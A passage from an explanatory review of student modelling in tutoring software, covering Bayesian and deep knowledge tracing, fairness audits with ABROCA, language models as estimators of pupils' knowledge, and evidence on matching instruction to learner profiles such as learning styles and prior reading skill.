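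Now suppose the questions are word problems in her second language. Even when she knows the skill, she understands only five questions in seven, and she guesses on the other two with the usual 20% success. She therefore gets 70% of the questions right when she knows the skill, so her true slip rate is 0.30. The same wrong answer should give an *L*′ of 0.12 / 0.60, or 0.20, and a new estimate of 0.28. The tutor's estimate of 0.17 is too low because it treats her difficulty with the language as evidence that she doesn't know fractions. The tutor also raises its estimate too much after a correct answer, from 0.40 to 0.78 when the right figure is 0.73.

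These errors add up across skills. Suppose she already knows the skill, and the tutor moves on when *L* reaches 0.95, the usual threshold. She would need fewer than four questions on average if her true slip rate were 0.10, and about six if it were 0.30. Over 100 skills, the higher rate would mean about 200 unnecessary questions, while a classmate with the lower rate who knows just as much mathematics moves on to new material.

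### When the model is wrong about how pupils learn

A tutor can also move pupils on too early. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning a skill from each question, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance. They fitted a single BKT model to a mixture of the two, as a developer with one pool of data would, and got a learning rate of about 10%. That is about twice the slow learners' true rate, so a few lucky guesses can push the estimate of a slow learner's knowledge over the threshold.

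When the tutor declared mastery, 5.5% of the slow learners had not learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast ones. This is a mild failure, because a threshold of 0.95 allows an error rate of about 5%. Giving each type of learner its own model changed the figures to 3.0% for slow learners and 2.0% for fast ones.

The second simulation is more worrying. Pupils improved a little with every question, as in the additive factor model, another common account of learning. BKT cannot represent partial knowledge, so the fitted model treated many of their errors as slips and set the slip rate at 0.41. When it declared mastery, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance, which few teachers would call mastery. Using separate models for the two types left the gap at 11 points, because each model still assumed that a pupil either knows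 a skill or doesn't. A tutor using the additive factor model instead brought both types above 95%.

Doroudi and Brunskill don't conclude that tutors should abandon BKT. Giving every pupil the same amount of practice was much worse, and would have needed about 46 unnecessary questions per pupil to get the gap as small as BKT did in the first simulation. They consider an outcome equitable if all pupils reach the same level of knowledge, however long it takes, and they are explicit that this is a value judgement. Someone who cares more about slow learners' time might judge differently. For example, when the tutor used the additive factor model on the all-or-nothing learners, nearly everyone learned the skill, but the slow ones did 19 unnecessary questions on average and the fast ones 10.

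Simulations can't show how often these errors happen in schools, but both kinds could affect the same child. The tutor may make a second-language pupil repeat skills she knows because the questions are wordy, and may move her on from others too early because she learns more slowly from explanations in her second language.

### Deep knowledge tracing

Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) replaces BKT's four parameters with a neural network. The network processes a student's answers in order, each coded by skill and whether it was right. After every answer, it updates a list of numbers and uses them to calculate the chance of a correct answer on each skill. The version that *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* tested uses 128 numbers. DKT can learn that success with fractions predicts success with ratios, whereas standard BKT tracks each skill separately.

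The numbers in DKT's list, like an autoencoder's hidden numbers, have no defined meaning because developers train the network only to predict the next answer. *DIKT* (2026) criticizes most deep models for this. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) tries to limit the problem by building explicit rules about mastery into the network, and reports that the network's predictions then follow pupils' answers more consistently.

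The two methods also estimate different probabilities. BKT estimates the probability that a pupil knows the skill, while DKT estimates the probability that she will answer correctly. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, applied the same thresholds to six models on four public datasets. On records from ASSISTments, an American mathematics platform, a threshold of 0.80 let pupils move on in 89% of cases with BKT but 11% with DKT.

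Neither result looks like a sound decision about mastery. The BKT model moved pupils on after an average of 1.4 questions, and its predictions were only slightly better than chance. With DKT, the invented pupil might never move on, because if she knows the skill but gets only 70% of the word problems right, an accurate prediction for those problems would stay near 0.70 however long she practised.

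Raising the threshold has drawbacks too. Pupils with the strongest earlier records moved on up to 3.26 times as often as those with the weakest, though some of that difference must reflect real differences in knowledge. Stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance. Meng and colleagues also cite a randomised study in ALEKS in which a stricter mastery rule modestly improved retention, so a developer has to weigh retention against access to new material.

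### ABROCA

To compare how well a model predicts for two groups, researchers usually start with a ROC curve. Suppose the software labels an answer "likely correct" whenever its predicted chance of being correct is above some cut-off. For each possible cut-off, the ROC curve plots the share of correct answers that get the label against the share of wrong answers that get it. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

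Two groups can have the same AUC although their curves differ, because one curve may be higher on the left and lower on the right. ABROCA, the absolute area between the curves, counts both differences:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC₁(*x*) − ROC₂(*x*)| d*x*, for *x* from 0 to 1

Here *x* is the share of wrong answers labelled "likely correct". ABROCA is 0 when the curves are identical. If one group's curve is higher throughout, ABROCA equals the difference between the AUCs.

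ABROCA misses a kind of bias that matters a great deal for tutoring, because a ROC curve depends only on the order of the predictions within a group. If a model lowered every second-language pupil's predicted chance by ten percentage points, ABROCA would not change, even though more of those pupils would fall below any given threshold. Detecting this bias requires checking calibration, which is whether predictions of the same probability come true equally often in each group.

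### The 2026 audit of deep models

Until recently, most research on the fairness of knowledge tracing concerned BKT. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited four deep models on two datasets. One was 15.9 million multiple-choice answers from 118,971 pupils on Eedi, a mathematics platform. The other was OULAD, from which the audit used 166,875 assessment submissions by 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution.

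The models differ mainly in how they use a student's earlier answers. DKT summarizes them in its running list of numbers, and DKVMN divides them among memory slots for different concepts. SAKT gives more weight to the relevant answers. AKT does too, but it also discounts older answers and learns a difficulty value for each question, as in the Rasch model.

| ABROCA by comparison | DKT | DKVMN | SAKT | AKT |
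|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi, economic disadvantage | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Eedi, gender | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| OULAD, gender | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| OULAD, area deprivation | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Pupils count as economically disadvantaged here if they qualify for free school meals or the pupil premium, which are British markers of low family income. All four models predicted these pupils' answers less accurately than other pupils'. To check whether chance could explain the gap, Dang and colleagues shuffled the group labels 200 times, and no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one.

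The gender results are less stable. On Eedi the gap was negligible. On OULAD the models predicted women's results less well, and three of the four gaps remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. But OULAD records marks out of 100, so the researchers had to choose a cutoff for a correct answer, and they chose 70. With a cutoff of 60, no model had a significant gender gap. With 40, the official pass mark, the gaps were about twice as large as with 70. Auditors who used different cutoffs could therefore reach different conclusions from the same records.

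AKT was the most accurate model on Eedi, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.757 to 0.765 for the others, but it also had the largest gap (ABROCA) between disadvantaged pupils and others. Removing its question difficulties brought both its AUC and its ABROCA back to about the level of the other models, which is good evidence that they caused both increases. Dang and colleagues conclude that the extra accuracy partly harms disadvantaged groups, which seems too strong. AKT's AUC rose by about four points overall while the gap widened by only half a point, so predictions for disadvantaged pupils almost certainly improved too, though slightly less. Dang and colleagues suggest going back to an older model as one response to a failed audit, but this would narrow the gap by making predictions worse for everyone.

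Two standard remedies, reweighting and adversarial training, failed. Reweighting makes some training examples count for more, so that each combination of group and outcome has its proper influence. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts a student's group from the main model's internal numbers, and trains the main model to prevent this. Neither changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015, except that adversarial training on OULAD cut AKT's gender gap from 0.019 to 0.004 while lowering the model's AUC from 0.839 to 0.711. The internal numbers seem to have held little information about group, so removing it could not help much. The gaps may come from the data, for example from noisier answers in some groups.

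A gap of 0.018 means that, for every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model puts about two more pairs in the wrong order for disadvantaged pupils than for others. No teacher would notice a gap of this size in one child's lessons. Dang and colleagues call such gaps small and don't claim that they harm anyone directly.

A cut-off can exaggerate the difference between disadvantaged pupils and others. When the models predicted "correct" for every answer with more than a 50% chance of being correct, the two groups' predicted success rates differed by about 11 percentage points, while their actual rates differed by only 7. Some exaggeration is normal when a cut-off turns probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, but many tutors make decisions this way.

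ABROCA also varies between skills, which the average doesn't show. AKT's highest ABROCA for a single skill was 0.122, more than five times its overall figure. Small samples inflate ABROCA, so even shuffled labels gave a median of 0.018 per skill, compared with 0.029 in the real data. Up to 39 of 195 skills had a gap that was unlikely to be due to chance.

The audit has no results by first language, so it can't show how these models would treat the invented pupil. Even for family income, 71% of the Eedi pupils had no recorded status.

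### Two studies of Bayesian tracing in MATHia

In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024) found that Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) performed nearly equally well across groups of pupils. They studied 5,856 pupils who used MATHia in one district in the north-eastern United States. BKT's AUC was 0.790 for the 1,296 English learners and 0.780 for everyone else. The largest difference in AUC between groups was 0.017 when they were defined by a single characteristic, and 0.033 when characteristics such as ethnicity and special needs were combined. The setting was favourable to BKT because MATHia's developers have spent more than two decades adjusting its content to fit the model.

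*Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (Stinar, Lee and colleagues) compared the weakest quarter of readers with the rest among 8,549 pupils using MATHia. An algorithm had estimated reading ability from each pupil's first work in MATHia, so the weaker group probably mixes second-language pupils with other struggling readers. Across all skills, prediction errors were about the same size in both groups. On the skill "apply exponent", however, the model predicted success 26 percentage points less often for weak readers, while on "geometric transform" the difference was only 1 point. Reweighting made no real difference here either.

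A 26-point gap in predictions may not all be bias, because weak readers did answer fewer questions correctly. In the first year of data, they got 69% of first answers right, and the other pupils got 78%. The model predicted 71% for weak readers and 75% for the others. On average it slightly overestimated weak readers, as expected from a model fitted to a mixture of pupils. This resembles the result of Doroudi and Brunskill's first simulation.

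The two MATHia studies are compatible, because AUC measures how well a model ranks answers within a group, and an average over many skills can hide a problem with a few of them. Neither study could have found the error in the worked example, because both capped the slip rate at 0.10. Researchers often do this to stop the model from fitting absurd values, but a capped model cannot represent a pupil who knows the mathematics and still gets 30% of the word problems wrong. Stinar and colleagues suggest the better solution of treating reading as a separate skill in the questions that need it. A wrong answer to a wordy question would then lower the estimates for both reading and fractions, and the pupil's results on questions with few words would show which one was causing the difficulty.

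### Language models as estimators

A chat-based tutor could instead ask its language model what the pupil knows. Two studies tested a simplified version of this by having language models predict pupils' next answers.

In December 2025, *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* compared DKT with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on ASSISTments records. The language model received a pupil's past questions, with the skill and result for each, and had to predict whether the next answer would be correct (1) or wrong (0). Its AUC was 0.69 before training on pupils' records and 0.77 after, compared with 0.83 for DKT. DKT trained in under a minute, while the language model took 198 hours on much more powerful hardware.

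The same study measured how often each model's estimate moved the wrong way, for example by falling after a correct answer. This happened in 50% of the untrained language model's updates, no better than chance, and training reduced it to 45%. The paper describes DKT's updates as stable and generally in the right direction, but 41% of them went the wrong way. With the values used for the pupil above, BKT's estimate always rises after a correct answer and falls after a wrong one unless it is already very low.

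Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Eedi, ran a similar comparison on 1,600 Eedi pupils in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*. Each model predicted 40 answers per pupil.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three specialised tracing models | 71.8 to 72.8% |
| Llama 1B, trained on pupils' answers | 71.0% |
| Predicting "correct" every time | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% |
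| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% |
| Llama 1B, untrained | 33.5% |

None of the untrained language models beat the rule of always predicting "correct". The untrained Llama did badly partly because it often failed to answer in the required format. Running a specialised model for 100,000 pupils would cost less than $2 a year, compared with $1,230 to $24,741 for the language models.

These results don't prove that language models are unable to estimate what a student knows, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model can do it just because it converses well. The specialised models had learned from 512,000 answers by other pupils, and once a very small language model had learned from those answers too, it came within two points of them. Both studies also used small models that are now far behind the best ones. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* cites work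 in which GPT-4 matched deep tracing models on single predictions when it had detailed text about the questions.

### Tracing from dialogue

Language models have a clearer advantage when the evidence is a conversation. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024) treats each tutor turn as a test question and each reply as a right or wrong answer. A language model identifies the skills each question requires, and the system estimates the pupil's mastery of them from everything said so far.

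In *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) also account for the difficulty of the tutor's question. They ask a language model to rate the pupil's knowledge as good or bad and the next question as hard or easy. From the relative probabilities the model assigns to the two words in each pair, they calculate the pupil's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *d*. A version of the Rasch formula then converts *θ* − *d* into the chance of a correct reply.

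On 393 real tutoring dialogues from Eedi, this method had an AUC of 0.653, compared with 0.649 for an earlier language-model method and 0.52 to 0.56 for tracing models that ignored the text. The text therefore contains useful evidence, but an AUC of 0.653 is still a weak basis for decisions about one child. The AUC was higher, at 0.766, on dialogues in which GPT-3.5 played the student, but a simulated student may be easier to predict than a real one.

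Huang and colleagues present the ability and difficulty estimates as interpretable, and a teacher could read them more easily than a list of 128 numbers. But the prediction depends only on the difference between the two estimates, so good predictions can't show that the ability estimate is right. If the system put a second-language pupil's ability and the difficulty of her questions both one unit too low, every prediction would stay the same. A language model also decided which replies counted as correct, so a right answer in awkward English could be recorded as wrong.

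Dialogue could still help the pupil. If she writes "I make the bottom same, then add top", she has shown that she understands common denominators, even if her final answer is wrong. A system that scores only right and wrong answers would miss this evidence.

### Predicting an answer is different from measuring mastery

Nearly all the studies above judge a model by its predictions of answers inside the same software. That is a reasonable test of a forecast, but a mastery estimate makes a further claim about why the pupil will succeed or fail. In BKT, the chance of a correct answer is

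P(correct) = *L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*

With a guess rate of 0.20, a model that puts the pupil's probability of mastery at 0.40 and her slip rate at 0.10 gives her a 48% chance of answering the next word problem correctly, and so does a model that uses 0.56 and 0.30. The models differ in how likely she is to know fractions, but a single forecast can't show which is right. A more accurate network wouldn't help if it had only learned to predict wrong answers from her on wordy questions.

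The list of skills can also be wrong. Adak and colleagues point out that a mistaken or overly coarse list produces mastery estimates that are consistent with each other but educationally wrong. If the tutor counts both word problems and bare sums as "adding fractions", it will average two different success rates into one number that is accurate for neither.

A developer could check the mastery estimate with a short, separate test of fraction sums that contain no words. Giving it to every pupil whose estimate has reached 0.95 would show whether second-language pupils do as well as the rest. Corbett and Anderson similarly compared an early version of BKT with a separate test. According to Doroudi and Brunskill, weaker students still scored lower on that test, even after the model's parameters had been adjusted for each student and it predicted that nearly all of them had mastered the material.

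## Whether matching instruction to a profile improves learning

A tutor could know exactly how well a pupil reads and still not know whether simplified text would help her. An accurate verbal score predicts how much she will learn from a science lesson, since children who score 82 usually learn less than children who score 110. But if the gap between those groups is the same with the simplified text as with the full text, the score doesn't help the tutor choose a version.

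An equation makes this clearer. Let *x* be a pupil's verbal score, in standard deviations from the average, and let *m* be 1 if she gets simplified text and 0 if she gets the full text with a glossary:

learning = *a* + *cx* + *bm* + *dxm*

Switching a pupil with score *x* from the full text to the simplified one changes her learning by *b* + *dx*. The term *cx*, which reflects how well the score predicts learning from the full text, cancels. A test could therefore predict school results very well and still be useless for choosing between the two texts.

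If *d* is not zero, the effect of the text depends on the pupil's score. Psychologists call this an aptitude-treatment interaction, where "aptitude" can mean any characteristic of a pupil and "treatment" means a way of teaching.

### Crossing and non-crossing interactions

An interaction doesn't by itself justify teaching pupils differently. Both rows of this table of invented test marks contain one.

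| Pattern | Weaker readers, simplified text | Weaker readers, full text | Stronger readers, simplified text | Stronger readers, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 60 | 54 | 70 | 78 |
| Non-crossing | 50 | 54 | 60 | 78 |

In the crossing case, weaker readers do better with simplified text and stronger readers with the full text, so a tutor that can tell them apart can help both. In the non-crossing case, the full text adds 4 marks for weaker readers and 18 for stronger ones. The interaction is large, but both groups do better with the full text, so a tutor that gave weaker readers simplified text would lower their marks.

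*Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) sets a standard of evidence for the claim that matching instruction to a student characteristic improves learning. Researchers must sort students by the characteristic, randomly assign the students in each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The results support the claim only if the method that works best for one group differs from the method that works best for another.

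In the equation, the best choice changes where *b* + *dx* equals zero. Say the full text is 0.10 standard deviations better for the average pupil, so *b* is −0.10. If *d* is −0.15, the best choice changes at a verbal score of 90, and the pupil with 82 would gain 0.08 standard deviations from simplified text. If *d* is only −0.03, it changes at a score of 50, and nearly every child, including her, would learn more from the full text. The tutor's cut-off of 85 ought to come from a calculation like this, which requires a teaching experiment and can't be done from test norms alone.

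Real interactions often don't cross, meaning that the same teaching method is best for everyone even though some students gain more from it. For example, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger note in *Is it really a neuromyth?* (2024) that students who know little about a topic tend to gain more than others when a lesson adds pictures to words. It still makes sense to add the pictures for everybody. The main exception is when help is expensive. A school with too few human tutors should assign them to the pupils who would gain the most, even if every pupil would benefit from one.

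### Learning styles

The best-known way to match teaching to a profile is to sort students by learning style, usually the format in which they say they prefer to receive information. "Visual" learners get diagrams and "verbal" learners get text. Pashler and colleagues cite an earlier review that described 71 such schemes, and one company was selling its questionnaires for about $5 per student. The teaching assistant described earlier, whose prompts include Felder-Silverman preferences, takes the same approach.

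People have fairly stable preferences about how they learn, but Pashler and colleagues found only one study that arguably met their standard for showing that matching lessons to those preferences improves learning. In that 1999 study, Robert Sternberg's team tested 324 gifted high school students, picked out 112 who were clearly strongest in analytical, creative or practical ability, and randomly assigned them to different versions of a summer psychology course. Students whose version matched their strength did better on two of three kinds of assessment. However, the result appeared only in heavily processed scores, after the team had removed outliers without explaining why.

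In 2006, Massa and Mayer ran three experiments using a computer lesson about electronics. Some students got help screens with extra text and others got diagrams. They tried nearly 20 measures of visual and verbal style, and none identified students who needed one kind of help rather than the other. Students' preferences were also almost unrelated to their measured abilities.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger reopened the question. Across 21 studies with 1,712 participants, students did better with matched than with mismatched teaching by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57), which would be a respectable effect for any teaching method.

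A school can give every student the better method instead of matching instruction to each student's profile. In one of the 21 studies, with 62 participants, "auditory" learners scored about 2.2 standard deviations higher with auditory material than with visual material, and "visual" learners also scored higher with auditory material, by about 1.4. Averaged over both groups, matching beat mismatching by about 0.4 standard deviations, so the study counts in favour of learning styles. But giving everyone the auditory material would have beaten matching by about 0.7.

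Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found that matching helped at least two style groups on 11 of 42 learning measures (26%), counting any difference above zero as help. If matching had no effect, a study comparing two groups would still show positive differences for both by chance about a quarter of the time. Chance would produce this result less often where one method was better for everyone, so a few of the 11 may still reflect a real benefit.

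All 21 studies lasted a single session, and most fell short of the meta-analysis's quality standards. In 85% of the studies, the final sample excluded people whose style was unclear, though a tutor has to teach those students too.

Expectations may explain some of the benefit of matching. In one experiment cited in the meta-analysis, researchers gave students false results from a learning-styles test. The students learned more from material that matched the false label, but not from material that matched their real answers. Most of the pooled studies asked about preferences shortly before the lesson, so students might easily have guessed which version was supposed to suit them.

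Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger consider the benefits of matching too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use. They point to design changes that need no profile. For example, letting students listen to the words that accompany a picture instead of reading them has an average effect size of 0.70.

Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) summarises a later review of 17 meta-analyses, which found that matching had an effect of only 0.04. The review also found an average correlation of 0.24 between learning styles and achievement, but attributes this partly to studies that confuse styles with strategies. For example, a student who says she likes to draw diagrams may do well because drawing diagrams is a good way to study, and it might help her classmates too. An earlier mini-review, *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, also found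 no overall improvement from matching. The reviews' estimates of the average effect differ, but none is a good reason for a tutor to ask children about their learning styles.

### Cognitive scores

Scores for memory, reasoning and processing speed measure abilities rather than preferences, so they may seem a sounder basis for teaching. Critics of cognitive profiles in special education mostly object to their use in diagnosis. A profile that works poorly for diagnosis might still help a teacher choose a method.

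The evidence that matching instruction to a profile improves learning is weak. *Meta-analysis of Academic Interventions Derived from Neuropsychological Data* (Burns, Petersen-Brown et al., 2016) pooled 37 articles on extra help in reading and mathematics, grouped by the kind of test data the help was based on.

| Data behind the extra help | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Cognitive functions | 0.17 |
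| Reading fluency | 0.43 |
| Awareness of the sounds in words | 0.48 |

Burns and colleagues conclude that teachers should plan extra help from direct measures of academic skill. This is good practical advice, but the comparison has limits. The three rows come from different studies, and the programmes that used reading data may have taught more useful things. Also, 86% of the articles used the data to decide who should get help. Only 14%, or about five articles, used them to design the teaching, which is what a profile-driven tutor does. There is therefore little evidence that cognitive scores fail at that task, and even less that they succeed.

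A tutor could instead try to strengthen the weak ability itself. In *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, Aksayli, Sala and Gobet pooled 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial programme that trains working memory. They found consistently near-zero effects on abilities that the programme doesn't practise directly. A child with poor working memory would probably gain more from a tutor that gave shorter instructions than from one that set memory games, though this also needs testing.

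Grouping children by the source of their difficulty has also had disappointing results. *Reading and language intervention for children at risk of dyslexia* reports a randomised trial with six-year-olds who had a family history of dyslexia, a language impairment, or both. The type of risk made no difference to how well they responded. But the programme had only small, short-lived effects on the skills it taught and none on word reading, so any difference between the groups would have been hard to detect.

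Supporters of profiles can reply that most studies sort children by one characteristic at a time. Tetzlaff, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Modeling Interactions Between Multivariate Learner Characteristics and Interventions* that differences in how learners respond to an intervention are hard to demonstrate because learners vary on many dimensions at once. An effect could depend on a combination, such as weak decoding with strong vocabulary. This is plausible, but it makes a profile harder to justify, because differences between a child's scores are less reliable than the scores themselves, and each extra dimension leaves fewer children in each group.

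### Prior knowledge and specific skills

The case for tailoring is much stronger when the profile records what a child already knows. Pashler and colleagues, though sceptical about learning styles, call it undeniable that the best teaching method often differs between students, particularly with their prior knowledge. For example, a lesson on common denominators won't help a child who has already mastered them or one who doesn't yet know what a fraction is.

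The strongest experimental evidence comes from Carol Connor's research on early reading. Reading Rockets describes her team's 2004 study of first-graders' progress in decoding, the skill of turning print into words. Explicit phonics lessons help beginners on average, but the study found that the best kind of teaching depended on what the children could already read. Connor's team had predicted that children with stronger skills would progress faster with more independent work and less explicit teaching.

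Connor's team then built software, A2i, that turns such findings into recommendations. It starts from a statistical model that predicts a child's reading in spring from her scores in autumn, the amount of each type of teaching, and the interactions between them. The software sets a target for spring and works backwards to the minutes of teaching needed. A much simplified version, with invented numbers and one type of teaching, might be

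spring score = 10 + 0.8 × autumn score + minutes per day × (1 − 0.01 × autumn score)

To reach a target score of 55, a child who scored 50 in autumn needs 10 minutes a day and a child who scored 40 needs about 22. If an accent made the first child's score ten points too low, she would get 12 more minutes of the lesson a day than she needed. But a teacher working with her in a small group would have a good chance of noticing the error.

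Connor's team tested the approach in several randomised trials. One of the first-grade trials, reported in *Individualizing Student Instruction Precisely*, covered 461 pupils in 47 classrooms and recorded the teaching each child actually received. *Effective Classroom Instruction* reports another, on word reading. The What Works Clearinghouse, which assesses education research for the American government, gave that trial's design its highest rating in a 2017 review of the same title.

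The third-grade trial shows most clearly what the method can and can't prove. It randomly assigned 33 teachers, with 448 pupils, to individualised reading instruction or to training in teaching vocabulary. What Works Clearinghouse's *Classroom instruction, child X instruction interactions and the impact of differentiating student* (2016) accepted the design with reservations because many pupils dropped out. Connor's team reported that individualised instruction improved reading comprehension by 0.20 standard deviations. That is a good result because the comparison teachers were also trained and taught about equally well.

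But teachers in the individualised group also spent more time with small groups and single pupils, which may help a child whatever her profile. The researchers also argued that pupils made more progress the closer their teaching came to the software's recommendations. But most pupils got less of the recommended teaching than the software advised. In meaning-focused lessons with a teacher, the average shortfall was about six minutes a day in the individualised classes and nine in the others. Coming closer to the recommendation therefore usually meant getting more teaching, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the right amount from that of a larger amount.

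The effects seem to accumulate. *A Longitudinal Cluster-Randomized Controlled Study on the Accumulating Effects of Individualized Literacy* followed children from first to third grade and randomly assigned their teachers each year. Children who had individualised reading instruction in all three years read best at the end. Connor told ASU News (*Study shows customized instruction improves reading proficiency*) that in any single grade "we never achieved truly educationally important impact". The control teachers had training in mathematics, so the trial compares individualised reading instruction with ordinary reading lessons and can't show how much of the gain came from individualising it.

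Even with those doubts, this evidence is far stronger than the evidence for learning styles or cognitive profiles. It supports profiles that use current reading and vocabulary scores, repeated tests, and a teacher who decides what to do with the recommendation, so it doesn't extend to a tutor that tests cognitive traits once and acts on the results without a teacher.

### Trials that come close to testing the profile

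An experiment could isolate the value of a profile by giving every student the same tutor and changing only whose profile it uses. Half the students would get lessons based on their own profiles, and half would get lessons based on the profile of another student picked at random. Both groups would receive the same mix of easy, hard, simplified and full lessons, so any difference in learning would have to come from the fit between lesson and student. Several recent studies come close to this design in different ways.

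*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* tested a decision rule at an American middle school where pupils practised mathematics on IXL. A remote human tutor spent about 7.5 minutes per session checking on each pupil whose previous state test score was below the median for her grade. Pupils at or above the median could ask for help, and got one to three minutes each on average. Pupils just below and just above the median are nearly alike, so comparing them approximates an experiment.

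At the median, growth in mathematics did not differ significantly between the two kinds of support. Regular visits seemed to help more the further a pupil was below the median, but that trend could easily have been chance (p = 0.25). On average, pupils who got regular visits gained more than the others by 75% of a normal term's growth (p = 0.065). Normal growth over the period was only three or four points on the test, so the difference is roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The same rule applied to every pupil, so the study couldn't compare it with sharing the tutors' time equally.

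*Personalization and the Homogenization Debate in AI-Adaptive EFL Reading* made a more direct comparison among learners of English as a foreign language. Two classes used software that adapted to their performance, one had a teacher who adapted the work, and one had no adaptation. The classes with adaptive software made the most progress. However, the paper acknowledges that with only four classes, the teachers or the mix of students could explain the difference.

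*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on preparation for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. Most of the 2,383 participants were students aged 18 to 23. After an hour with an AI tutor, students improved by about 6 percentage points more than a control group that watched unrelated videos. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains overall, although the result for verbal questions alone was inconclusive.

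Both kinds of tutor received a list of the student's mistakes on the first test, which is a simple profile of specific skills. The list probably helped, but because Northcutt and colleagues gave it to every tutor, we can't tell how much of the 6 points it contributed. Adding a fourth group, whose AI tutor didn't see the mistakes, would have cost little and let them measure this.

### What trials of whole tutors measure

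Most trials compare students who have a tutor with students who don't. The result combines the effects of the tutor's explanations, the extra practice, and the profile, and it also depends on what students do without the tutor. If a tutor raises scores by 0.20 standard deviations, the lessons might add 0.15 and the profile 0.05, or the lessons might add 0.25 and the profile might subtract 0.05. The trial's result would be the same in both cases, and the developer could cite it as evidence for the profile.

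*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Jing Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors at the University of Maryland to add an AI assistant to their classes, while the others taught the same courses without it. Students with the assistant were less engaged and got lower grades. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) puts the loss at 0.37 standard deviations between sections of the same course. The result is a serious warning about the assistant, but the trial tested the whole product, so neither this loss nor a gain could show the effect of adapting to students. Google DeepMind's trial in Sierra Leone and Oreopoulos and Low's in Tennessee, both from 2026, also tested whole products.

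Liu's other study, of a mathematics tutor called Goblins in Arizona, is weaker evidence even on whether the product as a whole works. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. According to Barshay, Goblins also reached some English learners and pupils with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Liu suspects that this is because pupils could speak to the tutor, which speaks Spanish and six other languages. Goblins lets every pupil do this, so it doesn't need a verbal score to decide who can.

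How a school uses an AI tutor can affect learning more than any profile does. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, concludes that the effectiveness of AI-led tutoring depends as much on how teachers and parents fit it into a child's work as on the quality of the software. If a profile adds a few hundredths of a standard deviation, differences in how the tutor is used would make that gain very hard to detect.

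### When an adaptation reaches the wrong pupils

Even a crossing interaction improves learning only if the tutor can tell which pupils the adaptation helps and which it harms. Suppose simplified text raises learning by 0.15 standard deviations for pupils who need it and lowers it by 0.10 for everyone else, and that 160 pupils in a school of 1,000 need it. If the tutor's test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, it flags 128 of the 160 pupils who need simplified text and 168 of the 840 who don't.

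Only 128 of the 296 flagged pupils, or 43%, need what they get. The average effect on flagged pupils is

0.43 × 0.15 − 0.57 × 0.10 = about 0.01 standard deviations

The benefit and the harm almost cancel out. The 32 pupils whom the test missed get nothing.

Now suppose the specificity is only 70% among second-language pupils, because the test flags some who have no need but are unfamiliar with the language. The table shows the result for 1,000 pupils in each group.

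| | Specificity 80% | Specificity 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pupils who need the adaptation | 128 | 128 |
| Flagged pupils who don't | 168 | 252 |
| Share of flagged pupils who need it | 43% | 34% |
| Average effect on flagged pupils | +0.01 | −0.02 |

The same rule now slightly helps one group and slightly harms the other. If a school had 950 first-language and 50 second-language pupils, the average effect on all flagged pupils would still be about +0.01, and a trial that reported only that average would miss the harm.

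The rule breaks even when the share of flagged pupils who need the adaptation equals the harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit. Here that is 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%, which requires a specificity of about 77%. The calculation assumes that all wrongly flagged pupils are harmed equally. A wrongly flagged child close to the cutoff probably loses less than a strong reader whom the software has badly misjudged, so the actual harm depends on the size of the errors as well as their number.

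Changing the adaptation can help pupils more than improving the test can. Suppose the tutor added an optional glossary to the full text, and the glossary helped pupils who needed it by the same 0.15 standard deviations while the rest ignored it. Flagged pupils would gain an average of about 0.06 standard deviations in the first group and 0.05 in the second, even counting those flagged by mistake. Since the glossary would do no harm, the tutor could offer it to all 1,000 pupils, including the 32 whom the test missed.

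## How language-model tutors change their teaching when given student labels

Besides following rules that a developer can write and test, such as "offer everyone a glossary", a language model adapts its teaching in ways that nobody specified. If the prompt describes a pupil as an English learner, the model may change its vocabulary, its tone or which of her mistakes it mentions. These changes can make the teaching worse even when the label is accurate, and the developer may never find out about them.

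### How a profile enters a prompt

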